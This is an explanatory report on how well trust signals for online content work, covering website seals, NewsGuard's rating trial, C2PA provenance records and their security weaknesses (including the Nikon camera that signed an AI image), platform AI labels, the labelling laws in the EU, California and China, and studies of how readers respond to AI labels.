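Surveys and laboratory experiments have mostly found that seals make people more trusting, though these studies measure opinions or intentions. In an experiment with 209 undergraduates, *Third-Party Certification as an Online Point-of-Purchase Strategy* (Kim) found that trust in a well-known seal carried over to an unfamiliar retailer. *Assurance Seals, On Line Customer Satisfaction, and Repurchase Intention* (Park, Bhatnagar and Rao, 2010) found that customers were more satisfied and more willing to buy again when a vendor had seals. But *Consumer trust* (2007) surveyed 374 business students about giving personal information to websites and found that a third-party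 seal worked less well than a site's own privacy statement with a strong guarantee of security, which any dishonest shop can write.

### When readers doubt the certifier

A seal can also make readers suspicious. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Why so skeptical?*, a study led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They showed 757 people in the United States a website for a cloud storage service, which carried a "Trusted Cloud" seal from the Cloud Protection Alliance. The service, seal and certifier were all invented. Four groups then read different versions of a magazine article, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and the certifier as credible or not. A fifth group read no article.

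Bad news about either the seal or its certifier was enough to create doubt. People who read that both were sound had significantly less doubt about them than each of the other three groups. The group that read about a reliable seal from a dubious certifier considered the seal about as unreliable as the group that read bad news about both did. Good rules therefore cannot protect a seal if readers hear that its certifier is careless or dishonest.

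Participants who mistrusted the certifier also tended to mistrust the storage service that displayed the seal, partly because they thought the service was using it to manipulate them. People who disbelieved the seal were less confident that the service would protect their data. These links come from a statistical model of answers that each person gave in one sitting, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between articles.

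All five groups in Lins and colleagues' study saw the seal, so the study does not show that a dubious seal is worse than none. Participants who failed to recall the seal also had to look again at the part of the page that contained it, while real visitors could miss it. The magazine article gave participants information that few readers would look up. News about TRUSTe's missed rechecks, for instance, could lower trust in a TRUSTe seal only among people who had read the news and remembered the name.

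Trust in the issuer also mattered in *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on seals for AI systems. The seals did not generally make people trust a system more, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. A new certifier would therefore have to build its own reputation before its seal could increase trust in anything else. A national health service would start with an advantage among people who already trust it, but its seal may do nothing for people who don't.

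Wischnewski and colleagues also asked participants what they expected from seals for AI. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood this kind least. Earlier research on shopping found a similar gap. According to *Trustmarks*, from the Australian university QUT, more consumers came to recognise the marks over three years, but their knowledge of what the marks meant remained limited.

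### A trial of news ratings

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, avoids several weaknesses of ordinary seals. It rates sites without waiting for them to apply, so its coverage does not depend on which sites want a rating. Its browser extension marks reliable sources with a green shield and unreliable ones with a red shield, so readers do not have to notice that a seal is missing. The shields appear in search results and social media feeds as well as on the sites themselves, which lets readers see them before they click.

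Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the extension in a randomised trial in the United States between late May and mid-July 2020. They paid a randomly chosen group to install it and compared them with a control group. Both surveys were completed by 3,337 people, 968 of whom also provided data on the websites they visited. In the treatment group, 95% had the extension running when checked at the start, and 80% had it running both then and at another check in the last week.

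The shields did not measurably change what people read. The treatment group visited unreliable sites about as often as the control group, and the average reliability of its news was about the same, with all differences smaller than 0.08 standard deviations. The extension also did not make people better at recognising false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, or change their trust in the media. The study was large enough to rule out even small average effects on these beliefs and attitudes.

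One reason is that most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% had not visited a single unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial. The news they read scored 87.6 out of 100 on average, far above the 60 that NewsGuard requires for a green shield. In its response to the study, NewsGuard also argued that the average reader rarely encounters the sites it warns about.

Among the tenth of participants whose news had been least reliable, however, the extension raised the average reliability score by 5.4% while it was running. The effect grew to 8.6% in the first two weeks of July, after NewsGuard had begun charging and the free version had stopped working. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these readers had learned which sources to avoid.

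This is encouraging, because readers of unreliable sites are the people a warning is meant to help. But a tenth of the sample is only about 97 people, divided between the two groups. The researchers had not planned this comparison and made it after finding no effect overall. They found no significant improvement among older people, Republicans or people with weaker digital skills, who are all more likely to see unreliable news. Nieman Lab points out that they also did not test whether the heaviest users of poor sources became less likely to believe false claims, so reading better sources may not have corrected anyone's mistakes.

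The trial also tested the ratings under favourable conditions, because the researchers paid people to install the extension. People who install it without being paid may already be careful about their sources. In May 2026 NewsGuard extended the tool to show ratings next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite (NewsGuard, 2026). The 2020 results do not show whether people pay more attention to a rating beside a chatbot's answer than to one beside a search result.

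### Why shoppers respond more than searchers

These results conflict less than they seem to. In the large shopping test, the seal led to roughly one extra purchase for every 57 carts. That could happen even if most shoppers ignored the seal, as many did in the eye-tracking study by Kirlappos and colleagues. A study would need about 9,300 carts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so a laboratory study with 17 or 85 people would almost certainly miss it.

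The situations also differ. A shopper at the checkout has already chosen a product but has a reason to hesitate before giving a card number to a company that may be unfamiliar, and the seal is on the page where the shopper decides. Eysenbach and Köhler's participants spent an average of 69 seconds on each site. They were looking for an answer to a question, paid nothing, and could return to the search results at any time, so they had little reason to examine the site itself.

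On this account, the seal most likely to influence a health decision is one on an online pharmacy, where the buyer also has to pay an unfamiliar seller. A seal on an article about fever is less likely to, because a parent may read the dose off a table and leave within a minute. Readers would see the seal sooner if it appeared in search results, but NewsGuard's shields appeared there and had no measurable effect on the average reader.

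Reputation is another part of the explanation. A seal adds little to a name that people already trust, which is why seals made the least difference for large shops and returning customers. Among health sites, an unknown clinic's blog should gain more from a seal than a national health service's website.

Unknown sites are also the hardest for a certifier to judge, and they have the strongest reason to apply. Karimov and Brengman (2014), in *An examination of trust assurances adopted by top internet retailers*, found that retailers with stronger reputations used third-party endorsements less and relied more on their own policies and guarantees. Seals are therefore most common among the sellers buyers know least about, although a weaker reputation does not make a shop dishonest.

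Persuading more readers to act on seals therefore helps only if the certifier rejects enough unreliable pages. In the poorer of the two invented webs in the first section, 64% of sealed pages were unreliable. If each seal persuaded the same number of extra readers to follow a page's advice, most of them would be following advice from an unreliable page. To prevent this, the certifier would have to pass less than 6% of unreliable pages instead of 10%.

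## Signed provenance records for images, video and documents

A signed provenance record is harder to reuse than a seal's logo. It contains a short code computed from one file, so software can detect when someone attaches the record to a different file. The reader doesn't have to spot the fake or check a register. Most of these records follow C2PA's specification, first released in December 2021, and are called Content Credentials.

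### One photograph, step by step

Suppose the clinic in the fever example photographs its dosing syringe with a camera that supports Content Credentials. C2PA's specification includes a similar example. The camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the location and a thumbnail. Two kinds are required. One lists the actions that produced the file, such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the record to the file.

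This tie is a hash, a fixed-length number computed from a file of any length. C2PA allows three hash functions, and the shortest output, from SHA-256, is 256 bits long. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The calculation skips the part of the file that holds the record.

The camera then lists its assertions, with a hash of each, in a document called the claim, and signs the claim. To do this it uses a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. A matching public key is in the camera's certificate, in which an outside company, the certification authority, confirms which product the key belongs to. With H for the hash function, the camera computes:

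binding = H(photograph)

claim = H(binding), H(actions), H(camera details), …

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the private key made the signature, without learning the private key. If someone changes the photograph, it no longer matches the binding, and if they change an assertion, it no longer matches the claim. Changing the claim to hide either alteration invalidates the signature. The camera stores the assertions, claim and signature together in the image file, in a bundle that C2PA calls a manifest.

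The camera can also request a timestamp from a timestamp authority, an outside service that signs the current time together with a fingerprint of the signature. This shows that the signature existed by then. Without a timestamp, nobody can tell later whether the camera signed before or after its certificate expired. An offline camera cannot get a timestamp when it takes the picture, but other software can add one later if the certificate is still valid.

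Next, the clinic's designer crops the photograph. The camera's hash no longer matches the image, so an editing program that supports C2PA checks the camera's record and then writes its own, with a new hash, a list of the edits and a new signature. It keeps the camera's record inside the new one as an "ingredient". An ingredient can also be another picture pasted into the image or a prompt given to an AI generator. The designer may remove some of the camera's assertions, such as the location, but not the list of actions or the hash, and the editing program must note any removal.

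Finally, someone opens the published picture in a validator, a program that checks records:

1. It recomputes the hash of the picture and compares it with the stored one.
2. It recomputes the hashes of the assertions and checks the signature on the claim.
3. It checks that the certificate comes from an issuer on the C2PA Trust List. A second list covers timestamp authorities.
4. It may also ask whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

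The third step is necessary because anyone can create a certificate and sign a file with it. The hash and signature would then match, but the validator should report the issuer as unrecognised.

### Recovering a stripped record

A provenance record stays with an image only if every program that handles the image preserves it. In answers to earlier criticism, C2PA (2025) explains that social media platforms often remove or break records when they resize an image, and it offers two ways to recover them.

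An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny pixel changes that encodes an identification number. A validator can read the number from a resized copy and use it to look up the original record in an online store. Software computes a fingerprint from the picture's visible features, so a resized copy, which would have a different hash, has almost the same fingerprint as the original. The validator can then search the store for close matches. But two photographs of the same syringe on a white table might also match closely, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

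Both methods work only if someone has already stored the record. C2PA does not run a central store, and in September 2025 its members were still discussing how a validator should find the right store.

In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measure the durability of such signals, which is the probability that a validator can still recover a signal after a file has circulated online in the typical way, given that it could do so at the start. In an invented example, an embedded record has a durability of 0.2 and a watermark has 0.8. If they fail independently, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.84. If the record survives only when the watermark does, that probability is 0.8. Jia and colleagues warn that signals that look independent may fail together, for example when someone regenerates a picture with an AI model.

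### A true history of a wrong dose

A valid record from a trusted issuer shows that a particular product signed certain statements about a file, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. The record can be valid even if the scene in the picture was staged.

Suppose a paediatrician uses a phone that signs its recordings to film a video about fever, and in it recommends ten times the correct dose of paracetamol. Parents who check the record will correctly learn that the phone made the video and that nobody has altered it, but not that the dose is dangerous. If the clinic later cuts a sentence from the video, the new record may list the cut, but it won't show whether that sentence was a warning about newborns.

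The record may not confirm that the speaker is a doctor. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA's default trust list has covered certificates issued to hardware and software, so a "doctor's signed video" may have been signed by the doctor's phone. Version 2.0 also removed a type of assertion for endorsements.

The history can also have gaps. C2PA accepts that someone may edit a file with software that does not update the record, and that another program may later sign a new record. Anyone who relies on the file then has to trust the later signer about the file's earlier history.

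If phones sign every video by default, careful and careless doctors will have records equally often, so a record's likelihood ratio for accurate advice will be 1. Records are much more useful for determining whether a picture came from a camera or an AI generator.

For now, a missing record is almost no evidence that an image is fake. *C2PA content credentials*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reports that by mid-2026 only 15 of the 6,845 images IPTC had sampled (0.22%) had a record. If genuine photographs have records at that rate and fakes never do, a fake is only 1.002 times as likely as a genuine photograph to lack one. A reader who distrusted every picture without a record would reject nearly all the genuine ones.

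### Plain text on web pages

Most medical advice online is text, which was late to get Content Credentials. In September 2025 C2PA still listed text among the formats that could not hold an embedded record, although publishers could keep one in a separate file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) says that signed records work for text only in structured files such as PDFs and Office documents. It calls text watermarks unreliable for many purposes, because paraphrasing can remove them and detectors do worse on short passages.

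Version 2.3 of the specification, dated December 2025, added support for plain text files, as C2PA (2026) announced in February. Version 2.4 followed in April and provides three methods, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Encypher helped write the text specification and sells services based on it.

- For ordinary text, software encodes the record in invisible characters at the end. These characters can survive copying and pasting.
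- For structured files such as program code, it puts the record, or a link to it, in a comment or header.
- For web pages, it puts the record or a link in a part of the page's code that browsers do not display.

The clinic could use the third method to sign its fever page. A validator could then detect any later change to the dose table, such as a hacker moving a decimal point, but not a decimal point that the clinic's own author misplaced before signing.

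Web pages are also hard to sign because they change so often. If a site inserts a different advertisement or date into the page's code on each visit, the hash will not match unless the site signs every version. The record is also lost when someone rewrites the advice, for example when a content farm has a language model paraphrase the clinic's signed page.

### The camera that signed a flying pug

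A provenance record can pass every cryptographic test and still be false, as happened with a Nikon camera in 2025. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III in a firmware update on 27 August. Photographers could request a certificate through the company's online service and load it onto the camera.

Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. The flaw let the camera sign an image taken with another camera that had no certificate. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors published the company's notice the next day in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

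The suspension stopped photographers from getting new certificates but did not disable the old ones. Owners could keep signing pictures as long as they did not connect their cameras to Nikon's service, which would have removed the certificate. Horshack also got his own Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The hash matched the picture, the signature came from a real Nikon camera, and the certificate was genuine.

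About two weeks after confirming the flaw, Nikon told its users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension (Nikon Rumors and PetaPixel both quote parts of the email). Nikon said photographers could no longer use the affected records as proof of provenance, which applied to honest photographers as well as Horshack.

But validators still accepted the pug image after the revocation. The available tools could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but did not do so by default. When Horshack made a tool run the check, his images failed validation, as they should. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic. Nikon could not make validators run the check, because it did not control them.

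Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025 and write that Adobe's Inspect tool still accepted the signature "over six months later", but their paper is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after the start of November. A September revocation resolves the conflict. PetaPixel reported on 22 September, seven months before the paper's date, that Horshack's images already failed when a tool checked for revocation.

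### What the 2026 security analysis found

Golaszewski and colleagues tested C2PA's specification, several validators and the conformance programme, through which C2PA certifies products. They used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for finding ways a protocol can fail. They consider their study the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. One of the researchers works at the US National Security Agency (NSA). C2PA cites the NSA's earlier guidance on Content Credentials as an independent review.

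The researchers say C2PA has two security goals, to detect changes to the record and to the protected parts of the file. They add three they consider essential: the camera and validator should agree on the timestamp, validators should agree with each other, and any change to the file should be detectable. They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five. They say the underlying cryptographic methods are sound, but the specification combines them badly.

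The Nikon failure reflects the C2PA specification's choice to make revocation checks optional to protect privacy. When a validator queries a certificate's issuer, the issuer learns something about what the user is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators could instead download a complete list of revoked certificates, which would reveal less, but the specification forbids this. C2PA recommends that signing software fetch the certificate's status at signing and store it in the record. The stored status shows only that the certificate was good at that time, and Nikon learned of the flaw later. C2PA also allows someone to add a newer status, but a forger has no reason to do so.

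Timestamps have a different weakness. The timestamp protects the signature on the photograph, but nothing the camera signs refers to the timestamp, so someone else can replace it and validators will show the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement should make a file look newer than it is, not older. That could still mislead people if, for example, someone presents a photograph of a crowded ward from last winter's flu season as this winter's.

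Parts of a file can also change without breaking the signature, although the hash still protects an image's pixels. The specification lets the hash skip some data, such as the location, so that people can remove it later for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro used this option. When Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of its photographs, a certified validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. They suggest extra signatures to allow such removals safely.

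Validators sometimes give contradictory results, even about whether AI generated an image. For Horshack's picture, Adobe Inspect reported a valid signature and another certified tool, Verifieddit, reported an invalid one. Neither tool reported the revocation. A reader who tried both could not tell which was right.

Provenance records can also stop passing validation as they age. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA's specification, by contrast, says the record of its example photograph would remain valid indefinitely. Expired certificates are part of the cause. C2PA's remedy is to add a timestamp before the certificate expires, but publishers may forget. US election offices must keep records for 22 months, so the provenance records of some files could fail while the offices are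 still required to keep the files.

Certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products, and nobody examines how the products work or reads their source code. Two certified validators disagreed about Horshack's picture, which shows that the programme does not ensure that implementations "behave consistently and predictably", although *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says it does. That report comes from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes Content Credentials.

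In the abstract of their technical paper, Golaszewski and colleagues write that the programme has no defined requirements, but in their summary for policymakers they claim only that it has no security requirements for validators. The narrower claim fits C2PA's own account, which describes published security requirements for products that sign files. The team tested version 0.1 of the programme, so later versions may be stricter.

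Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Version 2.3 lets signing software state which version of the specification it followed. They had named the lack of this information as one cause of contradictory results, but stating it is still optional. Version 2.3 also allowed another hashing method to skip parts of a file, which creates more room for undetected changes. C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis. In its September 2025 answers, it defended the same general design as well established, because PDF signatures and secure websites also rely on certificates and trust lists.

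### Which signals deserve confidence

Young and colleagues are more optimistic, although they found many of the same kinds of weakness. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has a stake in the answer, but the researchers repeatedly warn against relying too much on these tools. They use "high confidence" when a validator can verify claims about a file's origin and changes with certainty under defined conditions. The table summarises their advice.

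| What the validator finds | What Young and colleagues advise |
|---|---|
| A valid C2PA record, signed in a secure environment | Show it to the public as a high-confidence result |
| No attached record, but a watermark that leads to such a record | Treat it as high confidence too |
| A valid record signed offline by a device with weak security | If shown, make the lower security clear |
| A fingerprint match | Leave it to investigators who can examine the file by hand |

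The watermark in the second row mainly helps find the record, and the record's signature provides the evidence. Young and colleagues also advise caution about making watermark detectors public, since an attacker could test altered images against them. They suggest safeguards such as using several watermarks.

Young and colleagues pay particular attention to "reversal" attacks, which make genuine pictures look artificial or artificial ones look genuine. For example, someone could use an AI tool to change a few pixels in the background of the clinic's syringe photograph. The new record would correctly list an AI edit, but a website that labelled the picture only "AI-modified" would discredit a genuine picture. They recommend showing where in the picture each edit occurred and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that readers could see that the edit hadn't changed the syringe.

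In their view, ordinary cameras that work offline cannot provide high confidence. They want manufacturers to add secure enclaves, isolated parts of a chip that protect keys and sensitive operations, to make a camera's private key harder to steal. Enclaves might not have prevented the Nikon failure, though, because the camera itself signed a picture that its sensor had not captured, so Horshack did not need to steal the key. Manufacturers must therefore protect the whole path from the sensor to the signature.

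The two reports disagree most about how C2PA should be used now. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on it for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures until it improves. Young and colleagues want platforms to display valid C2PA records by default. That recommendation depends on certificates that accurately reflect a product's security and on trust lists that respond to incidents, and the Nikon case shows that validators did not yet meet these conditions. A hospital could reasonably start signing its pictures now, since the record may help later, but a newspaper that receives a signed picture of a disaster should still check with the photographer.

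### C2PA as a certifier

Through its trust list and conformance programme, C2PA also acts as a certifier, but it certifies cameras, software and certificate issuers instead of websites. Until recently C2PA maintained the list internally and unofficially. Now an issuer can join the list if it meets C2PA's certificate policy, and makers of signing products and validators can apply for certification. Applicants sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that they comply. C2PA then adds approved products to a public list.

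C2PA does not mention fees in its account of the programme, so it is hard to compare the financial incentives with those of HONcode or TRUSTe. A conflict of interest is possible even without fees. Google takes part in C2PA and makes the certified Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA admitted TikTok to its steering committee in July 2026. Certificate issuers may also face commercial pressure because, as with website certificates, a camera maker turned away by one issuer could try another. C2PA can limit this by removing careless issuers from its list.

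C2PA's written rules require stricter checks than the self-assessments TRUSTe mainly relied on. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer is supposed to assess the product's design and current security, and to record a security level in the certificate. But if the evidence comes mostly from the applicant, this check is weaker than HONcode's, whose reviewers visited the websites they certified.

C2PA could improve this more easily than a medical certifier could, because a validator either rejects a revoked certificate or doesn't, while many questions about health have no definite answer. C2PA could test every validator on the same set of altered, expired and revoked files and certify only the validators that classified every file correctly. An outside laboratory could repeat the test at random, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend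 independent security audits, and Young and colleagues want C2PA to promote continual attempts to break its system.

Nikon's quick revocation compares well with TRUSTe's record on removal. However, Nikon was acting on its own product, so the case does not show whether C2PA would remove a large member's product against that member's will. C2PA also has less control over a withdrawn mark than the operator of .pharmacy does, because a revoked certificate still works in validators that do not check for revocation.

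## How provenance marks and AI labels reach readers and change their judgment

Few readers will open a validator. Someone scrolling through a feed learns that AI made a picture only if the generator wrote a mark into the file, the mark survived the upload, and the platform turned it into an AI label, a visible notice that the content was made or altered with AI. The reader must then notice and understand the label.

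### What platforms do with marked files

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of this whole chain. Reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its Content Credentials named AI as the source. They posted it to eight large platforms using the default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the clip, but viewers had to open the description to see the label, "Altered or synthetic content", which does not mention AI. The test used only one clip, so it could not measure how often each platform fails.

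Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran larger tests. In October 2025 it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

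In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table combines the results with an analysis by IPTC, whose standard tag for AI content is one of the marks platforms can read.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Marks it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta's IPTC tag |
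| Pinterest | 67% | Meta's IPTC tag and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's files, but not Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Apparently the IPTC tag, but not C2PA records |

Much of the failure comes from mismatched formats. Meta put the IPTC tag in a picture's ordinary metadata, while Google and OpenAI put it inside a C2PA record and used different versions of the specification. LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed the files of one generator out of three, which would explain why both scored 67% if the testers used the three about equally. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of mark. That would take little work but would not fix every missing label, because Indicator found that the upload device also affected whether a label appeared.

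These were also easy cases, because the testers used well-known generators and did not try to hide anything. A fraudster can choose a tool that adds no mark. Even Sora had a version for software developers that added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post.

Since March, YouTube has made its labels more prominent and begun to label some undisclosed photorealistic AI content automatically, according to Satish M (2026) in *AI Labels Everywhere*. Automatic labels can catch files without marks, but they can also be wrong. Jia and colleagues argue that a detector's score may be strong enough to justify a closer look at a file but far too weak to support a public accusation. Labeling a genuine photograph as AI-generated comes close to making such an accusation.

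The evidence from advertising is contradictory. Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule* reports that Meta has scanned every Facebook and Instagram ad since 1 June 2026 and labels AI images and video whether or not the advertiser agrees. But *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes an analysis of ads from 509 brands by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detectors. Its software flagged about one file in eleven as containing AI media, and almost none of those disclosed it. The detector will have flagged some genuine files, but even if about half its flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would be only about 0.1%. Some of the ads may predate Meta's change, or Meta's scanner may have missed them.

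### Who must mark and who must display

Until recently, marking and labelling were voluntary for platforms and AI generators. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU's rules applied and found adequate marking in only a minority. The EU, California and China have since made marking compulsory, but they place the duty to inform readers on different parties.

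| Rules | Who must mark the file | Who must show a label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Professional users who publish deepfakes, or unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, SB 942 and AB 853 | Providers with more than a million monthly users, for images, audio and video | Large platforms, from January 2027 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
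| China, labelling measures of September 2025 | AI services | AI services and the platforms that spread the content | Set by existing laws |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks to their output, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The extension covered only these marks, and the duty to show readers a label still began in August. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a publisher cannot meet this duty with the hidden mark alone, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools.

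The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary code that companies can sign to demonstrate compliance. The code also offers an optional EU icon in three variants. Young and colleagues had recommended that regulators support one standard mark that people everywhere would read the same way, but an optional icon only partly achieves this.

Enforcement has barely begun. Poland's AI office, the first national enforcement body of its kind in the EU, started work on 28 October, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Common technical standards for marks, and for detectors that can read each other's marks, were still unfinished when the December deadline passed, according to the same report. So the mismatch that kept LinkedIn from reading Meta's tag could persist even if every generator complies.

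The EU rules also don't ensure that a mark in a file reaches the reader. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a platform which only spreads other people's content has no labelling duty under Article 50 of the AI Act. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but the Act does not require this. Individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are also exempt, even if they post deepfakes on social media. If a private person generates and posts a video of a famous paediatrician recommending a dangerous dose, the generator must mark the file, but the AI Act requires neither the person nor the platform to tell viewers that it is AI-generated. Other laws, including the Digital Services Act, may still apply.

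California's rules will close this gap for large platforms. SB 942 requires large AI providers to embed a hidden disclosure and offer users a visible one. AB 853 postponed those duties to August 2026 and added new ones for platforms. From January 2027, large platforms must check uploaded files for provenance data, show users any information it contains about AI use, and not knowingly remove it. A platform that did what all eight did in The Washington Post's test would then break the law.

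SB 942 also requires providers to offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made a file. In August 2026, Indicator looked for such detectors at thirteen companies, found them at six, and fooled all but one. These failures could mislead readers, who may take a negative result as proof that a picture is genuine.

China's labelling measures give platforms the largest role. AI services must add hidden labels to the file's metadata and visible labels to content that could mislead people. Platforms must then check the metadata and mark content as AI-generated if they find the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected AI-generated if they find other traces of AI. These notices indicate how strong the evidence is, although readers may miss the difference between "possibly" and "suspected".

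### Labels on medical text

The EU's rule for text could matter most for health advice. Publishers must label AI-written text on public health, among other subjects, unless a person reviews the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission says the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and deliberately examine the substance, not just check the spelling.

In the EU, a clinic that has a language model draft its page on fever must label the page unless a paediatrician properly examines the draft. A label on medical text there should therefore mean that no expert has checked the advice. This would make it better evidence about accuracy than most AI labels, provided that publishers comply and reviewers do more than skim.

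But readers cannot infer the opposite from a page without a label. A person may have written it, an expert may have reviewed a model's draft, or the publisher may have ignored the law. The exemption for reviewed text also does not apply to pictures. An AI-generated image of a dosing syringe could count as a deepfake if it looks like a real photograph, because the definition covers objects that could plausibly exist. The fever page might then have an AI label on a harmless picture but none on the table directly below it, even if the table has a misplaced decimal point.

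Regulators will also struggle to prove that a publisher used AI. The Next Web (2026) describes a watermark for text from Anthropic's Claude models, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Like other text watermarks, it is hard to detect in short passages, and Anthropic acknowledges that detection also works poorly on factual writing, where accuracy may leave only one right answer. Both limits apply to a dose table, which is short and factual. The watermark also cannot show that a human wrote a text, identify text from another company's model, or distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Readers have even fewer ways to check. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the EU law but regretted that the public lacks effective detection tools.

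### Britain signs its own output

A publisher can also use provenance marks to show that its own content is genuine, without trying to expose anyone else's fakes. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, sees C2PA shifting towards this purpose because AI footage has become so hard to recognise by eye. Broadcasters want an unbroken provenance record from the camera to the viewer's screen. Some cameras can now sign video, but most specialist news-editing software and much of the equipment between the newsroom and the television set do not support the records.

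The UK government began a small trial of this approach in October 2026. Government Communications announced in *Content Credentials* that it would attach provenance records to some of its digital content over the following weeks. Readers, journalists and fact-checkers can put a file into a free tool, such as Adobe's Inspect, to see who created it, whether anyone edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official channel. Government Communications has not announced any results.

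To use the trial's tool, a reader has to suspect that something is wrong, save the file and open a separate website, whereas few people in the studies of older seals would even click on a logo. If the reader found the video on a platform that strips records, the tool will find no record to show. The government so far signs only some of its output, so a missing record proves little, and the trial cannot yet help people recognise a fake ministerial announcement. The tool should be more useful to a journalist who has the original file and wants to confirm that it is official.

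Before the government asks people to rely on Adobe's tool, it should also check that the tool no longer accepts files like the flying pug.

### What readers conclude from a record

If the provenance record survives and the platform displays it, it can change how people judge a post. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues showed social media posts to 595 people in the US and UK and asked how accurate and trustworthy each image or video seemed, with and without provenance information. The information often made people doubt deceptive posts, as supporters of C2PA hope it will, especially if it revealed that someone had combined several pictures into one.

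When records in the experiment were incomplete or invalid, some participants stopped believing honest posts. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content, although the two often differ. Honest pictures are likely to have incomplete records for years, so a platform that displays every gap could discredit many of them.

AI labels are simpler than provenance records. Research by Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara, cited by The Washington Post, found that such labels effectively told people that content was AI-generated. Problems arise from what people infer from that.

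*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 4,976 participants in the US and UK. Participants rated news headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling headlines as false. It was similar whether a person or AI had written the headline. It was also similar for true and false headlines, so the label did not help readers tell them apart.

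The second experiment suggested why. Participants assumed that AI had written all of a labelled headline without human supervision. That assumption would be roughly correct for text that a publisher must label under the EU's rules, which exempt text a person has reviewed, but wrong on a platform that labels everything made with any help from AI.

### Labelled health advice

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on health information in which the label did not always match the real author. In an online survey, 142 people read answers to general questions and to questions about symptoms and treatments. Half of them saw only answers written by human professionals, and the other half saw only answers written by a language model. Each participant saw some answers labelled as professional and some labelled as AI, without knowing that the labels could be false.

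Participants trusted the language model's answers more than the professionals', but they also trusted answers labelled as human more than answers labelled as AI, whatever their actual source. The kind of question made no significant difference. A laboratory study with 40 people, who each saw every combination, supported the findings about source and label. Their eye movements also differed with the source and the label, and software could use these and other bodily signals to predict with 73% accuracy whether a participant's trust was high or low.

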